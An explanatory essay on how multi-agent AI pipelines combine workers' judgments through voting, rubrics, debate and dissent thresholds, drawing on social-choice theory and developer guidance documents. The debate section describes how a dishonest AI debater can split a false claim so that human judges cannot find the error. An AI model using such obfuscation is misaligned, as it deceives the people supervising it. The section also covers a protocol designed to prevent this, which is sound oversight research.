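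Consensus did better on questions that mainly require knowledge, while voting and judges did better on those that mainly require reasoning. Adding agents could help, but longer discussions hurt. Having each agent write its own first answer, rather than improve a shared draft, also helped. Changing what the agents knew when they voted, such as by showing them how confident the others were, made little difference.

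The experiment does not test a rule for connecting subanswers, since every agent answers the whole question. Voting and consensus count conclusions, like the court that votes only on damages. By contrast, a judge that reads the arguments can take any path from them to an answer, much like the final responder in DiscernBench. The judge did well on reasoning questions, where a reader can check each step of an argument, but it is harder to check an argument that late delivery ought to count.

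### Adding up a rubric

A pipeline can also combine judgments with a written formula. In a rubric, a designer lists criteria, gives each a weight, and has a model check whether an answer meets each one. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria:

score = Σ w_i x_i / Σ w_i, where x_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if not.

Suppose the orchestrator weights security at 5, price at 3 and delivery at 2, and the company signs if the score is at least 0.7. The secure, affordable and late supplier scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8, so the company signs. Worker 2 can now object specifically to the weight on delivery, because if it were 4, the supplier would score 8 out of 12, or 0.67, and the company would refuse.

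Weights and a pass mark can express many rules, including "at least two of the three", but not all. For example, they can't express a company's rule of accepting suppliers that are secure and affordable, or punctual and insured, and rejecting all others. The weights for security and affordability must together reach the pass mark, and so must those for punctuality and insurance, so the four weights must add up to at least twice the pass mark. But a supplier that is only secure and punctual must fail, and so must one that is only affordable and insured, so the same four weights must also add up to less than twice the pass mark, which is impossible.

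One way to grade an answer against a list of criteria is to have a model judge each criterion and a program add up the weights of those the answer meets. Another is to show one model the whole list and let it decide how much each criterion counts toward a single overall grade. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) compared the two methods for training language models on medical and scientific questions, and training on the overall grade gave somewhat better results. When Anthropic tested its research system, one model grading everything in a single pass was more consistent and agreed better with people's judgments than several models judging accuracy, citations, completeness and other qualities separately.

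This looks like the opposite of the result for human experts, who on average predict less accurately than simple formulas. But most of those formulas had weights fitted to known outcomes, while rubric weights are usually guesses. Agreement with people is also different from accuracy. If people grade a report by overall impression, a model that does the same will match their grades, whether or not the impression is right.

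The overall grade is harder to challenge, though. A supplier that loses under the formula can see which criteria it failed and how much each one counted. With an overall grade, the model weighs the criteria for that one case without stating the weights, so worker 2 has no number to dispute.

### Designs in which someone can attack the link

Kaesberg also had a single agent challenge the final answer after the group had settled on it. The challenger could spot wrong answers, and could follow the reasoning if it saw enough of the discussion, but it could not directly improve the answer. An orchestrator could use a challenger like a nonbinding vote on signing, provided the challenger saw the whole file.

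Researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions they cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges. In some versions, a debater supports its claim by breaking it into subclaims, and the debate continues on one of these until it reaches a point small enough for the person to settle. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting a false claim so that its opponent can tell something is wrong but cannot find the error.

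Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) changed the roles to prevent this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability of being true, not find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. Brown-Cohen et al. prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing effort as its opponent, as long as the answer does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

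Suppose the prover argues for signing with the supplier, and its subclaims are that the supplier is secure, that its price is within budget, and that the company should sign with any supplier that meets both conditions. The estimator might give these probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.3. The debate then turns to the third subclaim, where the late delivery and the six months of stock are relevant. But if the prover lists only the first two, the estimator's honest answers help the prover, and the judge has to notice that the third is missing.

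A program could prevent that by automatically adding the subclaim "if all the others are true, the conclusion follows" to every list. One addition is enough because the estimator's objection is about who supplies the rule, not about inference itself, as the Tortoise's is.

The agents solving the Towers of Hanoi saw the rule but could not reject it. The specialists in DiscernBench could recommend any action but never saw how the final responder would use their advice. An experiment could give the specialists a written rule for combining their findings and let them object to it. The rule would be correct in some cases and missing a condition in others.

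The researchers would have to count objections to the correct rule as carefully as objections to the faulty one. Suppose the specialists object to 80 per cent of faulty rules and 20 per cent of correct ones, and one rule in ten is faulty. Then about 31 per cent of their objections would concern faulty rules (0.08 out of 0.26). A person who reviewed every objection would still find a faulty rule about three times as often as one who checked rules at random, but an orchestrator that dropped its rule after each objection would mostly drop correct ones.

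## Whether members must accept the rule for the conclusion to be theirs

Suppose the orchestrator in the supplier example has the right rule. The warehouse holds six months of stock, the late delivery does no harm, and the company is glad it signed. Workers 2 and 3 still think the company should have refused.

If the workers are copies of one model doing a job for one company, this hardly matters. Their objections were evidence about the rule, and that evidence turned out to be misleading. But suppose three companies buy together and each sends its own agent. Company 1 owns the warehouse. Companies 2 and 3 keep no stock, so their production lines will stop if the parts come late. Their agents also object to a rule that ignores delivery, and Company 1's warehouse doesn't answer their objection.

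An orchestrator can have two reasons to consult a worker about the rule: the worker may have relevant information, and the result may bind the worker or whoever it acts for. To get information, the orchestrator should consult whoever has the most, and it gains little from nine copies of a model that make the same mistakes. If it consults companies because they will pay for the parts, it has to consult each of them, even one that knows nothing about purchasing, and a company that sends nine agents should not get nine votes. Both reasons usually apply when agents represent different companies, since company 2's agent also has the information about company 2's production line.

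### Agents that stand for lawmakers

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, built agents that stand for members of the Swiss parliament, drawing on the votes, speeches and documents of 138 lawmakers from 2003 to 2023. For twelve proposals that later went to a popular vote, each party's agents reviewed drafts of a joint statement of the party's position. In each of five rounds, a mediator model wrote four candidate statements, and each agent reported what a candidate got right about its lawmaker's position, what it left out, what it distorted and how far the agent agreed overall. The program turned the agreement into a score from 1 to 5 and adopted the candidate with the highest average. The mediator then used the comments to write the next round's candidates.

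Gudiño-Rosero divided each party's lawmakers into factions by their voting records, and counted a faction as represented if its agents' average score was at least 3.75. The joint statement clearly represented more factions than the party's own press release on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats and 9 of 10 for the centrist party Die Mitte, but on only 3 of 7 for the Evangelical People's Party. Die Mitte's press release and the joint statement both opposed a proposed climate fund. The joint statement added worries about pressure on the cantons and too much centralisation, so the review changed the party's stated reasons but not its conclusion.

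These results depend on how well the agents stand in for the lawmakers. Their scores for press releases correlated with scores based on the same lawmakers' speeches at 0.68 for the Social Democrats, but only 0.25 for Die Mitte. This weakness matters more here than it would among advisers, because better advisers can outvote a mistaken one, but no other agent can supply the objection that a misrepresented lawmaker would have made. Gudiño-Rosero took one precaution, tying each agent's position to the lawmaker's recorded vote instead of letting the agent vote for itself.

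### Accepting a rule without agreeing with it

Pettit thinks that a group which gives reasons for what it does must hold itself to its own judgments and to the connections between them, much as a person must. Suppose a purchasing group has told suppliers that it will accept any supplier that is secure and affordable. If it then refuses one because a majority now feels differently, neither its members nor anyone dealing with it can rely on what it says. In Pettit's view, a group that does hold itself to its judgments has judgments of its own, which may differ from what most of its members think.

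The argument assumes the connections belong to the group. A rule that an orchestrator makes up for three companies does not become theirs just because the orchestrator applies it consistently. But requiring all three to agree with the rule would be too strict. Judges apply laws they would have voted against, and the resulting judgment is still the court's.

It seems enough for the members to accept that the rule governs their decision, even if they think it is a bad rule. If the three companies signed a purchasing agreement that contains "sign if and only if secure and affordable", or that lets company 1 choose the criteria, the contract with the supplier is theirs, even if company 3 thinks the rule is foolish. If company 3 first learned of the rule when it received the bill, it has a fair complaint, even if the rule was a good one. Three copies of a model working for one company have made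 no such agreement and don't need one, because the rule and the conclusion both belong to the company.

### Overriding everyone

A group can follow its rule to a conclusion that every member rejects, as the employees in the pay-rise example could. In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (2005), the economist Klaus Nehring asks when that is defensible. In one of his examples, two partners would share the profits of an investment that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. The investment is worth making if the chance of both events happening is above 10 per cent.

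| | Chance of event 1 | Chance of event 2 | Chance of both | Invest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 90% | 10% | 9% | no |
| Partner 2 | 10% | 90% | 9% | no |
| Average for each event | 50% | 50% | 25% | yes |

Nehring assumes that the partners have told each other everything they know, so the 25 per cent contains no information that either lacks. He thinks they should not invest. Anyone who made them invest would be telling both that they ought to hold a belief they have considered and rejected. One could reply that two rational people who share all their information would not disagree, so at least one partner must be reasoning badly. Nehring answers that rational people may start from different assumptions, and that people have a right to make their own mistakes in their own affairs. He grants that a group's reasons might justify following a minority, but argues that when nobody in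 the group wants the outcome, the group would not be justifying it for anyone's sake.

Now suppose the two are trustees investing for a child. Nehring argues that their shared opposition then carries no weight of its own, because they have no stake and their judgments serve only as information. If the events are independent, the estimates for each event contain all the relevant information, so it shouldn't matter that each trustee is pessimistic about a different one. The trustees could therefore rightly invest, although a single trustee with either set of estimates would rightly refuse. Nehring admits that this looks paradoxical, and suggests that people who are responsible as a group form an agent that is more than the individuals in it, which is close to Pettit's view.

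The three companies are like the partners, and copies of one model working for one company are like the trustees. But Nehring's argument about trustees assumes that everyone accepts the rule. When the workers dispute the rule, their answers on signing show that they think delivery matters, which their answers on security and price do not. An orchestrator can use Nehring's argument to override workers who share its rule, but not to dismiss a unanimous objection to the rule.

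A group can't always avoid the conflict by choosing better thresholds. Suppose three workers share the rule "sign if the supplier does well on at least two of security, price, delivery and insurance". All three think the supplier is secure. Worker 1 also likes the price, worker 2 the delivery and worker 3 the insurance, so all three would sign. But only security gets a majority, so the group would not sign if it voted on each point and then applied the rule. If one vote were enough to carry a point, the group would sign in this case. But it would also sign if each worker liked only one point, each a different one, even though none of them would sign. Nehring proves that when a decision requires some but not all of four or more criteria, every method of voting separately on the criteria can override a unanimous conclusion, unless it always follows one member.

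Dividing the premises among workers has a similar effect. Suppose worker 1 alone decides on security and finds it adequate, while worker 2 alone decides on price and accepts it. Worker 1 thinks the price is too high and worker 2 doubts the security, so both would refuse, but the orchestrator combines their decisions and signs. If worker 1 has never seen the budget, it has little basis for judging the price, and the company can ignore its opinion. If each worker represents a company that will pay half the bill, overriding both is much harder to defend.

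### Choosing the questions

Even when members vote on the rule, whoever writes the ballot still has power over the conclusion. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich 2016) describes a central bank chair who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members disagree. He therefore takes that question off the agenda and asks whether growth will pick up and whether growth would bring inflation. Both pass, as in the earlier central bank example, and together they imply that prices will rise.

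A rival who controlled the agenda could undo this with another pair of premises for the same conclusion. Suppose the rival asks about wages instead of growth:

| | Growth? | "If growth, inflation" | Higher wages? | "If higher wages, inflation" | Inflation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
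| Majority | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The chair's two questions commit the board to predicting inflation, while the rival's two give it no reason to expect any, even though every member answers sincerely in both cases. Dietrich allows that the chair may not be acting in bad faith and may simply believe that inflation is coming. An orchestrator could likewise reverse an outcome just by splitting the task in the way that seems natural to it.

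Dietrich looks for voting methods that would prevent this. He requires that the group's answer to a question never depend on which other questions are on the agenda, and that changing the agenda never reverse something all members accept, even implicitly. On almost every agenda with more than two issues, the only method that meets both requirements is to always copy the same member's answers.

The exception is an agenda whose propositions form a single scale, as in the dispute over the lowest acceptable security score, where the worker whose preferred score is in the middle decides. If the orchestrator asks whether the score should be at most 0.6, at most 0.7 or at most 0.9, adding or removing one of these questions does not change the answers to the others. An orchestrator can therefore safely write the ballot when the dispute is about one number. When it is about which factors count, the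 members need a way to add questions themselves. Any member of the central bank's board could then demand a vote on inflation, which would reveal the conflict, though somebody would still have to resolve it.

### Who answers for a wrong link

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. Under the company's standing orders, heads of department had to report any problem, and captains were to assume the ship was ready for sea if they heard nothing. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, so the captain heard nothing and sailed.

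Several people had failed in their duties, but the rule connecting their reports to the decision was also bad, because it treated the lack of a report as a yes. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, and managers had ridiculed the idea. The official inquiry criticised the company at every level. The manslaughter case against it still collapsed in 1990, because under English law then a company was guilty only if someone senior enough to embody it was personally guilty. Parliament changed the law in 2007 so that a court can convict an organisation when the way it manages its activities causes a death.

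Pettit uses the ferry case in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) to argue for holding groups responsible in their own right. Otherwise, he warns, people could organise themselves so that their group does harm for which no individual is fully to blame. An AI pipeline makes that easy. Suppose the warehouse is empty and the late delivery stops production. The workers were right about security and price, the orchestrator applied its rule correctly, and the designer may never have written a rule.

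The company should be responsible for the link, because it chose to let a program decide what mattered and could have checked. An orchestrator cannot pay damages, and blaming it would not make the next purchase safer. Worker 2 is partly at fault if it had a place to mention delivery and left it blank, but not if it was given no such place. If the members adopted the rule by vote, they are responsible for it together, arguably including those who voted against it but agreed to be bound by the result.

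None of this is possible if nobody knows where the rule came from, so the log should record the rule, who or what supplied it, and whether it was supplied before or after the subanswers came in. Otherwise an investigator will find two correct answers and a bad contract, but no error that explains how the answers led to the contract.

### Ways to give members a say

Kornhauser and Sager's metavote lets members vote on how the group counts their votes, but not on the rule. Its weakness is that members can usually see which method favours which side. In the contract case, judges 1 and 2 oppose damages. If the judges choose the method by its result, they will vote two to one for voting on the outcome, so the metavote will split the same way as the outcome vote. A court is more likely to argue about the method on its merits than three companies buying together once, because it will use the same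 method in later cases.

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit describe a straw vote in which members vote on one proposition at a time and check each result against what the group has already accepted. If they find a contradiction, they discuss whether to give up a premise, the conclusion or the rule. In the contract case, one judge changing their mind on validity, breach or damages would be enough to remove the contradiction, but giving up the doctrine would take two judges.

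This fits Pettit's view well, because the members themselves bring the group's judgments into line. But it takes time, and AI agents may revise the wrong judgment. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, agents stopped mentioning important facts as they talked, and a model tested by Ko and colleagues tended to follow a misleading majority. Workers who correctly found a supplier secure might abandon that finding only because it was the easiest one to change. An orchestrator could reduce the risk by letting workers revise a premise only if they cite something in the file. It would also need a fallback for discussions that end without agreement.

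Recording dissent is easier. The company signs and notes in its log that worker 2 thought delivery should count. The note doesn't affect the current purchase and is useful later only if somebody reads it. A company that reads such notes can check how often contracts signed over that objection went badly, which is the evidence it needs to compare the two rules. A separate record also keeps disagreement visible. Gudiño-Rosero warns that a joint statement can absorb minority concerns into one voice and hide controversies that voters need to see. However, a note in the log does little to make up for the stopped production lines at companies 2 and 3.

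The group can give dissent more force by treating the rule as a default that a set number of objections suspends. The decision then goes to a person, or back to the companies. Suppose nine workers each object with probability 0.1 when the rule is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, independently of one another:

| Objections needed | Suspended when the rule is right | Suspended when the rule is wrong |
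|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 23% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 5% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 73% |

Requiring three objections works well here, but less well if the workers often think alike. If they all share one judgment half the time, three objections suspend only 79 per cent of wrong rules, but also about 8 per cent of right ones. Each suspension delays a purchase and takes somebody's time, and three workers who merely dislike a supplier can cause a suspension.

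When agents represent different people, the group should count objections per person represented. The European Union has a similar procedure for national parliaments, which get two votes per country. If parliaments with a third of the votes object that a draft law interferes in matters better left to the member states (a quarter for some justice matters), the European Commission has to review the draft, though it may keep it. Parliaments reached the threshold three times between 2009 and 2019. The Commission withdrew one draft, while denying that the draft had broken the principle at issue, and kept the other two. Because this kind of threshold guarantees only a review, a company that could lose its production line might reasonably want a veto, even though the other two parties would then get one too.

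### What developers tell their models

AI companies publish documents about how their models should treat instructions, and these settle by default some questions about an orchestrator's authority. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes operators, who build products on the models, from users, who converse with them. When one Claude model directs others as subagents, it acts as an operator, a user, or both towards each of them. Whatever the subagents send back counts as information, and the orchestrator need not obey any instructions in it.

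Anthropic wants Claude to treat an operator much like a manager whom an employee trusts within limits. Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction if it could have a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one, but should be more suspicious of instructions that could do more harm. Anthropic's example is an airline that tells its customer-service model not to discuss the weather. A new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to appear to predict delays. By the same reasoning, a Claude worker told to consider only security and price should assume the company may have reasons for ignoring delivery.

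The worker may still object. In Anthropic's example, a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, and Claude can voice its concerns but should then do as the user asks. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to take part in serious wrongdoing. For an ordinary purchase, this amounts to an external rule with room for dissent. But the passage on orchestrators only assigns roles and includes no instruction to ask for objections, so a pipeline's designer should add one. Anthropic expects to publish more detailed guidance for systems with several agents.

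OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its core as a "Chain of Command", which assigns a level of authority to instructions from sources including OpenAI, developers and users. These levels determine what the model should do when instructions conflict. The framework also covers instructions that leave gaps, especially when a model works as an agent and has to fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. For example, a model told to "assess this supplier" may have to decide what that means, and the criteria it chooses can be the whole rule. These documents also change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, so a worker's response to a rule built on a mistaken assumption may depend on which version its developer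 trained it to follow.

An orchestrator has less authority over agents that represent other people. Anthropic says that when Claude negotiates for one person with an agent acting for someone else, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side, but it doesn't represent the other side's interests and need not follow the other agent's instructions. If company 1 runs the orchestrator, company 2's agent is in the same position. It need not accept company 1's rule unless company 2 has told it to, for example by instructing it to follow the criteria in the purchasing agreement.
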